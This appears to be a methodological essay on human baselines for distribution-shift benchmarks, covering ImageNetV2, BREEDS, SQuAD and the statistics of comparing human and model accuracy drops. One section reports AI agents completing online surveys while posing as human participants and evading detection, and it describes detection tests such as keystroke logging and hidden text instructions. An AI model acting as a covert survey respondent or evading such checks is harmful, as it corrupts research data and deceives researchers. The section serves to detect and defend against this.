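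Researchers have no agreed standard for choosing whom to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people across many abilities, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. This makes sense if the aim is to describe what people in general can do. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, has no human baseline, on the grounds that the result would depend on how experienced the modellers were, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. Instead, it provides a correct worked solution to every task. These solutions show that the tasks can be done, which is enough to make the benchmark tractable, but not how often a competent person would succeed.

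Practice usually raises scores too, because people stop misreading the instructions and learn where the boundaries between classes lie. The effect depends on which items they practise on. If people practise on source items and learn the right answers, they are in much the same position as a model trained on source data. Feedback on target items can teach them the shift itself. Their score then resembles that of a reference trained on target data, and is no longer evidence that someone who knows only the source examples should generalise.

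Pay and attention affect how much of their ability people use. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Justin Sulik of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich estimates that 5% to 10% of online responses are junk, depending on the platform. He partly blames researchers who set long, boring tasks and pay badly.

Careless answers lower the human score, but they also make the drop in human accuracy from source to target items look smaller. Suppose every item has two options, and careful people score 95% on source items and 85% on target items. If a tenth of the participants click at random, the averages become 90.5% and 81.5%, so the drop shrinks from 10 points to 9.

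Researchers try to catch careless participants with attention checks, questions that anyone who is reading will get right. Kang and colleagues paid $14 an hour and kept only people who failed at most two of eight checks. They removed one person from the group that saw the original options. That person's median response time was a tenth of a second, and their accuracy was 30%, close to guessing. Removing such people raises the average, which is reasonable as long as the rule doesn't depend on answers to the test items, because a researcher who removed people for scoring badly would be choosing the result.

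### Average, best person or majority vote

The same answers can give different human scores, depending on how the researcher combines them. The average describes a typical participant. The best individual score is always at least as high, and part of the difference is luck. If 20 people each have a true accuracy of 81% and answer 100 questions, chance alone will give their scores a standard deviation of about 4 points (√(0.81 × 0.19/100) = 0.039), and the highest of the 20 will be around 88% on average. It is fairer to pick the best person by their answers to half of the questions and report their score on the other half.

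A majority vote usually raises the score as well, because it removes slips that only one or two people make. If five people are each right 81% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 95% of the time. In practice, people tend to get the same items wrong, so the gain is smaller.

The HumanVQA counts allow an estimate of how much majority voting raises the human score. Under guided search, the average participant scored 81.0%, while the majority vote was right on 89% to 93% of the 960 items, counting ties as correct. This range comes from comparing the vote with the best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, which answered 93.5% of the items correctly, or about 898. It missed 28 items that the majority got right. The majority missed between 32 and 71 items that any given model got right, so it was right on between 855 and 894 items. Six models beat the average participant, but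 only Gemini-3.8-Flash clearly beat the vote.

Voting does not help on items that most people get wrong. If each person has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of five people is right only 32% of the time. Voting also hides disagreement, because a three-to-two split counts the same as a unanimous answer. People were unanimous on 45% of the items under guided search but on only 22% after a glimpse. Researchers need the individual answers to find ambiguous items.

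### When crowd workers use AI

All these figures measure human performance only if people gave the answers themselves. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about collecting written answers from crowd workers. Of the 100 who had done this, 44 had noticed answers produced by a language model. Those with more than five years' experience were more likely to have noticed them, which suggests that less experienced researchers had missed some. Asking participants not to use AI reduces the problem but doesn't end it. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which up to 24% of participants used a language model after being asked not to.

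Some workers go further and let an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser, complete the whole study. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people they met in person. Five tests separated the two groups well. Only 2.4% of the people failed at least one of these, while every commercial agent given simple instructions did. When the researchers ran their survey on seven online platforms, the failure rate was 6.0% on Prolific and 41.0% in a sample from Mechanical Turk, the marketplace the BREEDS study used.

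Not all of those failures were AI, since people who paste in text or look up answers can also fail the tests. Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, told the Association for Psychological Science that he had held video interviews with participants whose answers looked automated and found real people, often abroad and with poor English, who wanted the money. An earlier study by Prolific staff and others found a much lower rate of AI responses. The study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. The two studies disagree about how common AI responses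 are, but both found that Mechanical Turk was the worst source.

To see what this does to a human baseline, let *q* be the share of answers that come from a model, *h* the accuracy of people working alone and *m* the model's accuracy. The measured "human" accuracy is

(1 − q)h + qm,

so the measured gap between people and the model is (1 − q)(h − m). Suppose people score 95% on both source and target items, while the model falls from 95% to 65%. If a fifth of the answers come from a model like that one, the human target score will appear to be 89%. People then seem to lose 6 points that they never lost, and the test looks partly to blame for the model's failure. Where models are better than people, the same contamination raises the human score instead.

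Ordinary attention checks are a weak defence against AI-generated responses. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed the checks to catch human error, and that language models follow complicated instructions well. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reports that Westwood built an agent that evaded detection 99.8% of the time.

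Recording how people type was the best single test Zhang and colleagues found. Typing that was unnaturally fast or uniform, too few keystrokes and suspicious pasting exposed every agent running on simple instructions, and no verified person failed. Instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads and a person can't see, also worked well. Several tests together caught more cases than any single test. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of real people failed them, so it is worth trying tests on verified people first. One expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that passed, but the agent took 22.5 minutes on a survey that people finished in about 8, and it cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Researchers who keep their tests secret and change them often are therefore harder to cheat.

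None of this reliably catches someone who asks a chatbot for the answer and then types it in by hand. The surest protection is to supervise people in person or over live video, which costs more. The task can also help. Most of the evidence on AI use comes from surveys and written answers, and people have less to gain from consulting a chatbot about a picture they can sort with a single key press. They also have hardly any time to capture the picture if it disappears after 80 milliseconds instead of staying on the screen.

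### Which procedure suits which question

To test whether a task can be done, researchers should give people good pay, plenty of time, the full-resolution picture and a way to zoom in. They can also recruit experts and take a majority vote. These conditions can't add information to a picture that lacks it, so a high score is still good evidence that the answer is there. Poor testing conditions can make a solvable task look impossible, as the V* scores show. Undisclosed AI use does less harm here than elsewhere, because if a chatbot works out the correct answer from the picture, that also shows the picture contains it. It doesn't show that people can do the task or that source examples are enough to learn it, and an answer that someone looked up shows none of these things.

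To compare how well people and models do a task, both should be tested under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the model. For visual questions, Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard, because models also receive the question together with the picture, though they do not regard performance under guided search as the limit of human ability. They also advise using the same answer options and scoring for both. An average human score should be compared with the score of a single model run. If people's answers are combined by vote, the model should also be allowed several attempts and a vote.

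Test conditions for people and models will never match exactly, partly because models have viewing conditions of their own. When Kang and colleagues cut the detail that Qwen2.5-7B received per picture from 1,280 units to 16, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. It beat the average person under guided search at full detail but not at the lowest setting. A comparison of people and models therefore needs to describe what each saw, on both the source and the target items.

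## When do the numbers show that models, and not the task, are at fault?

Once people and a model have answered the same kinds of source and target items under comparable conditions, there are four scores to compare. Let H_S and H_T be human accuracy on the source and target items, and M_S and M_T the model's accuracy. Then

human drop = H_S − H_T

model drop = M_S − M_T

excess drop = (M_S − M_T) − (H_S − H_T).

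The excess drop is how much more the model's score fell than people's scores did. A large excess drop suggests that the model is at fault, provided that the human drop is small and neither drop is due to the chance selection of test-takers or items.

Suppose people score 94% on source items and 92% on target items, while a model scores 97% and 80%. The human drop is 2 points, the model drop is 17, and the excess drop is 15. Suppose also that people made 1,836 judgements on each set, the number the BREEDS design would give for 17 superclasses (17 × 3 rivals × 3 annotators × 12 photographs).

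### Points, ratios and odds

Subtracting accuracies treats every percentage point alike, which is misleading near 100%. An observer who drops from 99% to 98% makes twice as many errors, while one who drops from 60% to 59% makes only 2.5% more. A common remedy is to convert each accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale with no upper or lower limit. *Refining Bayesian hierarchical MPT modeling*, a paper on statistical models of memory, compares a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 with one from 0.55 to 0.65. Both are 10 points, but in log-odds the first is 1.21 and the second is 0.42.

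In the example, people's log-odds of answering correctly fall from 2.75 to 2.44, a drop of 0.31. The model's fall from 3.48 to 1.39, a drop of 2.09. The shift therefore divides people's odds of answering correctly by about 1.4 and the model's by about 8.

A third measure is *relative accuracy*, target accuracy divided by source accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues used it to compare training methods, because a method can change both source and target accuracy. Here people keep 97.9% of their source accuracy and the model keeps 82.5%.

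The right measure depends on what the shift does. If it spoils a fixed share of the items for everybody, for instance through wrong labels, strong and weak observers keep the same fraction of their scores, so relative accuracy is the natural choice. Log-odds suit a shift that makes every item harder by a similar amount. To compare the three measures, one can calculate, for each, what the model would have scored on the target items if it had lost only as much as people did.

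| Measure | People | Model | Model's target score if it had lost as much as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 2 | 17 | 95.0% |
| Relative accuracy | 97.9% | 82.5% | 94.9% |
| Log-odds lost | 0.31 | 2.09 | 96.0% |

The model actually scored 80%, so the choice of measure doesn't change the verdict here, but in other cases it does. Suppose people fall from 98% to 95% and a model falls from 85% to 75%. The model has lost 7 points more than people, but less in log-odds (0.64 against 0.95). *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* describes the general problem: two factors can simply add up on one scale and appear to interact on another. More data won't settle such a case, because the disagreement is about what counts as an equal loss.

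If a model scores higher than people on source items and lower than people on target items, its drop is larger than theirs on any scale that preserves the order of scores. The invented model shows this reversal, as did the BREEDS model on the two-way test.

On a log-odds scale, a perfect score is infinite, and a few wrong labels can make the best observer look the most brittle. If 5% of the target labels are wrong and the shift has no other effect, an observer who scored 99% falls to about 94%, a loss of 1.8 in log-odds, while one who scored 80% falls to 76%, a loss of only 0.2. It is therefore worth cleaning the labels before using this scale.

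A small drop on any scale can also come from incompetence. Someone who guesses between two options scores 50% on both the source and shifted sets, so shows no drop. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting where moving things will go next, therefore compares each model with a naive predictor that receives no map and no information about others nearby, as well as with a copy of the model trained without the shift. In a human study, source accuracy serves the same purpose as the comparison with the naive predictor. If people score barely above chance on source items, their small drop is no evidence that the shift is tractable.

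### How precise is the human drop?

If all the judgements in the example are independent, the standard error of the human drop is

√(0.94 × 0.06/1,836 + 0.92 × 0.08/1,836) = 0.0084,

or 0.84 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 1.65 points, so the drop of 2 points has an interval from 0.35 to 3.65.

But judgements made in one sitting are rarely independent. An annotator who misunderstands the grouping will get several of the 12 photographs wrong, and a careful one may get them all right. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of scores that come in such clusters. When every cluster holds m answers and any two answers in a cluster have correlation r, it amounts to multiplying the variance by

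1 + (m − 1)r.

With 12 photographs and a correlation of just 0.05, the variance is multiplied by 1.55 and the margin of error widens to 2.05 points. The interval runs from −0.05 to 4.05, which includes zero.

Answers cluster by person, and one person may take many jobs on a crowd-work site. If every annotator did ten jobs and the correlation stayed at 0.05 across all 120 answers, the variance would grow almost sevenfold and the margin would be 4.35 points. Researchers therefore need to record who did which job. They can recover some precision by giving the same people both source and target items, because general skill or carelessness then affects both scores and largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

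Model scores have the same problem when test questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score on DROP was three times the naive one. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, the evaluation literature has largely reported scores without error bars.

The standard formula also fails in small studies with high scores. If people classify 40 out of 40 images correctly, it gives a standard error of zero, whereas an exact binomial interval runs from 91% to 100%. *Position* (2025), a paper on tests of language models, argues against using the usual approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

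### Showing that people lose little

The interval from −0.05 to 4.05 doesn't show that the shift leaves people unaffected, because it is compatible with a drop of 4 points as well as with no drop. People show no significant drop, but a smaller study would have found that even more easily. With 300 judgements per set instead of 1,836, and the same scores and clustering, the interval would run from about −3 to 7 points.

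Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reports that around half of research papers present a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. This mistake is easy to make with human baselines, because their purpose is to show that people are hardly affected. For two of the BREEDS tasks, ENTITY-30 and LIVING-17, Santurkar and colleagues note that the difference between human source and target accuracy lies within the confidence interval. That is consistent with no drop, but the wider the interval, the larger the drop that remains possible.

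An *equivalence test* checks directly whether a drop is negligible. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest drop that would still count as negligible, and then tries to rule out anything beyond it. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the true difference is above the upper bound, and the second tests the hypothesis that it is below the lower bound. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, the difference is negligible by the chosen standard. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds gives the same answer.

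Suppose the researchers in the example had set the margin at 5 points before collecting data. With the clustering included, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points, so they can conclude that the human drop is under 5 points, whether or not it is exactly zero. The study with 300 judgements per set has a 90% interval from −2.3 to 6.3 points, so it shows neither that people lose accuracy nor that they keep it. If the margin had been 3 points, the larger study would have been inconclusive too.

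Researchers have to choose and justify the margin before they see the interval, because afterwards they can always pick one that passes the test. Tomek and colleagues give an example from physiology that applies well to benchmarks. A drug halves the force of a muscle, and acid build-up might be the cause, but earlier work shows that halving the force this way would take a change of about 0.3 pH units. They suggest bounds of 0.1 units. If the measured change stays within those bounds, acid build-up alone cannot explain the loss of force, and the researchers must look for another explanation.

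When models score lower on a benchmark's target items, the suspected cause is the difficulty of those items. If models fall by 17 points and people fall by less than 5, difficulty for people accounts for less than a third of the models' loss. The same 5-point margin would be useless for a shift that lowers model scores by 6 points. It therefore makes sense to run a few models first, set the margin from their drops, and then recruit people.

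### How many people and how many items?

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about more than the photographs they showed. The photographs are a sample, just as the participants are, and a different sample would have given a different score. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* observes that most scientists would distrust a brain-imaging study that compared five highly variable people with five others, yet many make essentially the same mistake when choosing what to show participants.

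Testing more people does not make up for having too few items. Suppose the share of people who get a photograph right has a standard deviation of 15 points across photographs. With 40 source and 40 target photographs, this variation in difficulty alone gives the human drop a margin of error of 6.6 points, even if thousands of people take part. Reducing that margin to 2 points would require about 430 photographs in each set.

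Miller finds the same limit when a model answers each question several times. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, repeated answers can remove at most two-thirds of the variance in its average score, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Sampling of items adds no uncertainty when a human study covers every item in the benchmark and the conclusion concerns that benchmark alone. A claim about unfamiliar dog breeds in general still depends on which breeds and photographs the benchmark contains. Sampling also matters less for corrupted images when each target image is a blurred or noisy copy of a source image, because the difficulty of the original affects both scores and partly cancels in the difference between them.

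The invented study had three judgements on each of 612 photographs per set. With the same 15-point spread, different people's judgements of the same photograph would have a correlation of about 0.35. Together with the correlation within sessions, this multiplies the variance by 1 + 11 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.35, or about 2.24. The 95% margin becomes roughly 2.5 points, and the upper end of the 90% interval rises to 4.1. The drop is still below 5 points, but by less than in the first calculation.

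The same quantities give the sample size. For an 80% chance of showing that the drop is below the margin, each set needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [H_S(1 − H_S) + H_T(1 − H_T)] × F / (margin − expected drop)²

judgements, where F is the factor for correlated answers. With an expected drop of 2 points, a margin of 5 and F equal to 2.24, n is about 2,000. Tightening the margin to 3 points would raise it to about 18,000, because the study would then have to distinguish 2 points from 3. F itself depends on the design: showing more photographs to more people, with fewer answers from each, makes it smaller.

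Sample-size rules from other fields are only a rough guide. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 words each. They derived this from reaction times, which vary differently from right and wrong answers. Their data also show why drops are better reported in points or log-odds than in standard deviations. The effect of a related prompt was 0.19 standard deviations when they averaged each person's times over 20 words and 0.87 when they averaged over 420, only because averaging over more words removed more noise.

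### Testing the excess drop itself

*Interaction effect*, a guide to comparing two differences, recommends testing the difference between them, which here is the excess drop, or the model's drop minus the human drop. Finding that the model's drop is significant and the human drop is not doesn't show that the model is more brittle, since two drops can be nearly the same size and still lie on either side of the significance threshold.

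If the invented model also answered 1,836 items in each set, its drop has a margin of about 2 points. Combined with the human margin of 2.05 points, this gives a margin of 2.9 points on the excess drop of 15 points. The excess is still far above zero with the wider human margin of 2.5 points. Testing people and the model on the same items can reduce the uncertainty if both tend to miss the same items.

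With the individual answers in hand, researchers can estimate everything at once. A mixed-effects logistic regression takes the log-odds of a correct answer to be

a + b·target + c·model + d·(target × model) + person + item,

where "target" is 1 for a target item and 0 for a source item, and "model" is 1 if a model gave the answer. The last two terms let some people be more accurate and some items easier than others. The coefficient d is the excess drop in log-odds with its sign reversed. One model in this equation counts as one participant, however many items it answers, so a conclusion about models in general requires several of them.

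### Judging a model against other models

Many robustness papers don't use people as the reference at all. They compare a model with the trend across other models. Taori and colleagues give the motive with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on source items and 75% on target items, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher target score, but it also started 10 points ahead and lost 14 points where the first lost 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they plot target accuracy against source accuracy for many ordinary models and fit a line, β. A model's *effective robustness* is its height above that line:

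ρ = target accuracy − β(source accuracy).

The method depends on the line fitting well, and it often does. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They plotted accuracies on a scale closely related to log-odds, because raw accuracies are bounded at 0 and 100% and can follow a straight line only over part of their range. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data typically moved it along the line but not off it.

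To see how this differs from a human baseline, suppose the shift in the invented example lowers ordinary models' accuracy by 2 units of log-odds. The line then predicts that a model with 97% accuracy on source items will score 81.4% on target items. The example's model scored 80%, so its effective robustness is −1.4 points, and it is about as robust as its peers. For people, whose source accuracy was 94%, the line predicts 68%, but they scored 92%, which is 24 points higher.

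The fitted line alone could not have shown that a score of 92% was possible. If a tenth of the target labels were wrong, every model would score lower, the line would drop with them, and effective robustness would barely change. Effective robustness near zero could therefore mean either that the test is fair but too hard for all current models, or that it is broken and nobody could pass it. Human scores far above the line rule out the second explanation. Taori and colleagues cite such evidence for ImageNetV2, where people score about as well as on the original images.

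A developer can't use a human baseline to tell whether a new training method has made a model more robust or just more accurate, because either would raise the target score and bring it closer to people's. Checking whether the model scores above the trend line for existing models does distinguish the two, and it requires no annotators. Among the more accurate models, Taori and colleagues found that the main ones above the line on new ImageNet-style test sets had trained on much more data. The gains were small, at 2.1 points for one network trained on 11,000 classes and 1.1 for another trained with 300 million extra images.

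Height above the line can also mislead, because a method can raise it by lowering source accuracy. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line on a test of whether a model stays correct across neighbouring video frames. But for one common network, such training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore also report how much a method changes target accuracy, which they call relative robustness (distinct from relative accuracy).

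A human baseline works equally well for shifts that have no good line to measure from. In *Accuracy on the Line*, the linear pattern was weak for tumour slides from a new hospital and for images with added random noise. On ImageNet-A the line bends, because the dataset contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than that network score near chance, and scores rise steeply among more accurate ones.

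The line also depends on which data count as the source. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when source accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was measured on YFCC. Each group did worse on the other's source test, which lowered the target score that the line predicted for it and made its actual score look high by comparison. Shi and colleagues therefore predict target accuracy from both source scores together. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test set, this reduced the apparent advantage of ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6.

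The excess drop has the same weakness. A model that was not trained on the source data may already have low source accuracy. Its accuracy can then fall less on the target items, so its drop can be close to the human drop even if the model does poorly on both sets.

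## Do people keep their accuracy on newly collected test sets?

BREEDS changes the kinds of object on purpose. A milder test is to collect new images by the same method as the old ones and see whether models score as well on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set this way and called it ImageNetV2. All the models they tried scored lower on it than on the original.

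### The recipe for ImageNetV2

ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each class and asked Mechanical Turk workers to pick out the correct ones. Recht and colleagues did the same with photographs uploaded to Flickr, a photo-sharing site, at around the same time as the originals. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. A picture's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who select it. Pictures that nearly everyone selects are usually clear examples of their class, while those that few select tend to be confusing or wrongly labelled.

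The grids also contained some original test images, so the researchers could measure selection frequency for both sets. They chose ten new images per class, 10,000 in all, to match the selection frequencies of the originals, and removed wrong labels by hand. The new set should then have been about as difficult as the old one.

Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new test set. The best model on the original images dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. The more accurate models lost slightly less, which is evidence against the suspicion that years of tuning had fitted models to the particular images in the old test set. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most.

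Recht and colleagues then made two more test sets from the same Flickr pictures, using different rules for choosing them.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in model accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Models were clearly more accurate on images that workers selected more often. The original images had an average selection frequency of only 0.71, so the matched set looked slightly easier by this measure, but models scored almost 12 points lower on it.

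The researchers also rebuilt CIFAR-10, where models lost 3 to 15 points, and ran a small test with people. Nine graduate students labelled the 5% of images in each set that the fewest models had got right. They averaged 77.2% on the old images and 78.0% on the new ones. This suggests that the new images were no harder for people, but the test used only 115 of them, so it could have missed a drop of several points.

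### Which answers should count?

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, ran a much larger human study on ImageNet itself. They first had to deal with images that show several things but have only one official label. One photograph is labeled "picket fence" although the fence is behind people in a gown and a suit. Some classes also overlap. For example, an African elephant with tusks belongs equally to the class "tusker".

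Shankar and colleagues used *multi-label accuracy*, the share of answers that match any of the labels judged correct for an image. To find those labels, they collected the answers of 72 models on 40,683 images, 20,000 from the original set and 20,683 from the three versions of ImageNetV2. Three of the researchers then spent three months judging all 182,597 distinct answers right or wrong. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the original images. The median model gained 8.9 points of accuracy when any correct label counted.

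### How five people learned a thousand classes

Few people can tell 118 breeds of dog apart, so five of the researchers trained for about two months. They practised on original ImageNet images that were not in the test, and did not train on ImageNetV2. They got immediate feedback and did extra drills on groups they found hard, such as terriers, monkeys and insects. They also wrote a guide to 431 of the classes and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience.

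The test mixed 1,000 original ImageNet images with 1,000 from ImageNetV2 in random order, so tiredness or growing skill would affect both sets equally. The five people could consult their guide and 100 training images of each class. They spent a median of 26 seconds per image, with some images taking up to 40 minutes, and a median of 36 hours on the whole test.

Afterwards they reviewed the accepted labels again, because a person might have given a correct answer that no model had proposed. They added or changed labels for about a third of the 2,000 images.

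| Test-taker | Original images (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

AdvProp and FixRes were among the best models of the time, and FixRes had been trained on a billion Instagram images. FixRes beat two of the five people on the original images but none of them on the new ones. As in BREEDS, the ranking reversed, so FixRes lost more accuracy than those two people, whatever scale is used to measure the loss.

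The five people's accuracy dropped by an average of 0.5 points. Even if they all made their mistakes on the same images, which is the worst case for precision, the 90% interval for the drop would run from about −1.1 to 2.2 points. The least affected model in the table lost 5.3 points.

### Animals and objects

Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 590 are objects and the other 410 are nearly all animals. Shankar and colleagues report scores for the object classes separately. Because their samples weighted every class equally, one can estimate the animal scores from the object scores and the overall scores.

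| Test-taker | Objects, original (%) | Objects, V2 (%) | Animals, original (%) | Animals, V2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five people | 98.4 | 97.9 | about 90 | about 90 |
| FixRes | 95.0 | 89.1 | about 96 | about 90 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.5 | 72.8 | about 87 | about 80 |

People's accuracy dropped very little on the new images, for both objects and animals. They were more accurate than FixRes on objects. On animals, FixRes led by about 6 points on the original images but only matched people on the new ones.

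The hardest images also differed between people and models. All five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27, and 19 of those showed objects, including a cup and a nail. Someone who can't tell two terrier breeds apart lacks knowledge that more training might supply, but it is harder to explain a model's failure to recognise a cup that way when it was trained on many labelled cups.

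### Can authors test themselves?

All five test-takers co-wrote the study, and three of them had already reviewed every test image and its labels. Those three avoided the data for six months before training began. The other two, D and E, had never seen the test images. They lost 0.9 and 0.7 points, about as much as the others, and scored higher than A and B on both sets. Memory of the images therefore can't explain why human scores stayed level.

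The authors also judged which of their own answers were correct. To limit bias, they could not look up what they had answered, and they mixed model answers in with the human ones. A labeller might still recognise, and be lenient towards, an answer that had taken 40 minutes to find. But this leniency would raise human scores on both test sets, so it would have little effect on the drop in accuracy between them.

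The study also does not specify which version of ImageNetV2 it used, as Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. If some images came from the two easier versions, accuracy would drop less for both people and models than on the matched set. The comparison between them would still be fair, because both labelled the same images.

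Five experts trained for weeks, learned the classes from source images, and kept their accuracy on the target images. This shows that the shift is tractable, but not how well ordinary people would do.

### Why the matched images did not match

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical reason for much of the models' drop in accuracy. They illustrate it with two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Suppose someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. These coins now have the same record as the trick coins, but each still has only a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip.

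Recht and colleagues had votes from about ten workers per image, so their selection frequencies also depended partly on chance. The Flickr pictures varied in quality, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered the originals. If a Flickr picture and an original both got eight votes out of ten, the Flickr picture was more likely to have received more votes by chance than its true selection rate would predict. Matching the pictures by votes therefore let too many that were harder to identify into the new test set.

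A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the Flickr pictures and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which leans higher, among the originals. If *n* workers vote on each picture, the matched set has the distribution

n/(n + α + β) × originals + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr.

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the matched set is effectively a random draw from the unfiltered Flickr pool. With 40 workers, this share falls to 9%.

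Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers look at each picture. The original ImageNet images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%, so the new images were harder to recognise after all. When the researchers repeated the matching on the 2019 data with only five votes per image, the drop in the models' accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their theory predicts.

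They then estimated how models would have scored if the true selection frequencies had matched. The average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. That figure depends on the curves they fitted to the votes, and two simpler methods left drops of 5.7 and 4.6 points. By all three estimates, at least half of the original drop came from how the images were chosen.

### Do level human scores answer the critique?

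The human scores seem to contradict this finding, because people should have lost accuracy too if the new images were harder. But selection frequency comes from workers who scanned 48 pictures at a time for a few cents, while the five labellers took as long as they needed. A hurried worker may pass over an unusual picture that a careful person could still label correctly.

People may have labelled the new images more slowly but no less accurately. The median labelling time was over a minute for 27% of the ImageNetV2 images and 23% of the original images, though that difference is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce.

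Engstrom and colleagues weaken the claim that models fail on a faithful copy of ImageNet. ImageNetV2 contains more unusual pictures than the original, which explains part of the drop in model accuracy. The human scores show that people can still label these pictures correctly, so the models' wrong answers on them still count as errors.

This argument would fail if people were so close to 100% that extra difficulty could not show in their scores. One way to check is to compare the drops in log-odds, where the three models lost between 0.54 and 0.90. If people had lost the same amounts, their average would have fallen from 95.2% to between 89% and 92%, but it fell only to 94.6%.

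The check is much weaker for objects alone. People's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.9%. If their log-odds had fallen as much as the models' did, they would have scored between 96.4% and 97.2%. The difference is only four to nine images out of 590, so people's near-perfect scores are weak evidence about whether the shift made objects harder.

Animals give a better test because people's accuracy on them could have fallen further. By the same calculation, it should have dropped from about 90% to between 78% and 85%, but it stayed at about 90%. This evidence also has a weakness, because people who mislabel a dog when they don't know the breed would probably mislabel it in a clear photograph too, so an unusual photograph may not lower their accuracy any more.

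### Four new test sets for SQuAD

In their SQuAD study, Miller and colleagues also tested people on newly collected data. They built one test set from new Wikipedia articles and three from other sources: *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Crowd workers wrote the questions and answers for all four under the same instructions, so the main difference between the sets was the source text.

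The study scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit. *Precision* is the share of the chosen words that appear in the reference answer, and *recall* is the share of the reference answer's words that were chosen. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reference answer is "stainless steel handle" and someone picks "steel handle", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. When a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The final score is the average over all questions, times 100.

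The human test-takers were again authors of the study. Each practised on 500 training questions with feedback and then answered about 1,000 questions from each set. The models were more than 100 entries from the SQuAD leaderboard.

| New test set | Human drop (F1 points) | Average model drop (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| *New York Times* | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Reddit | 2.9 | 14.0 |
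| Amazon | 3.0 | 17.4 |

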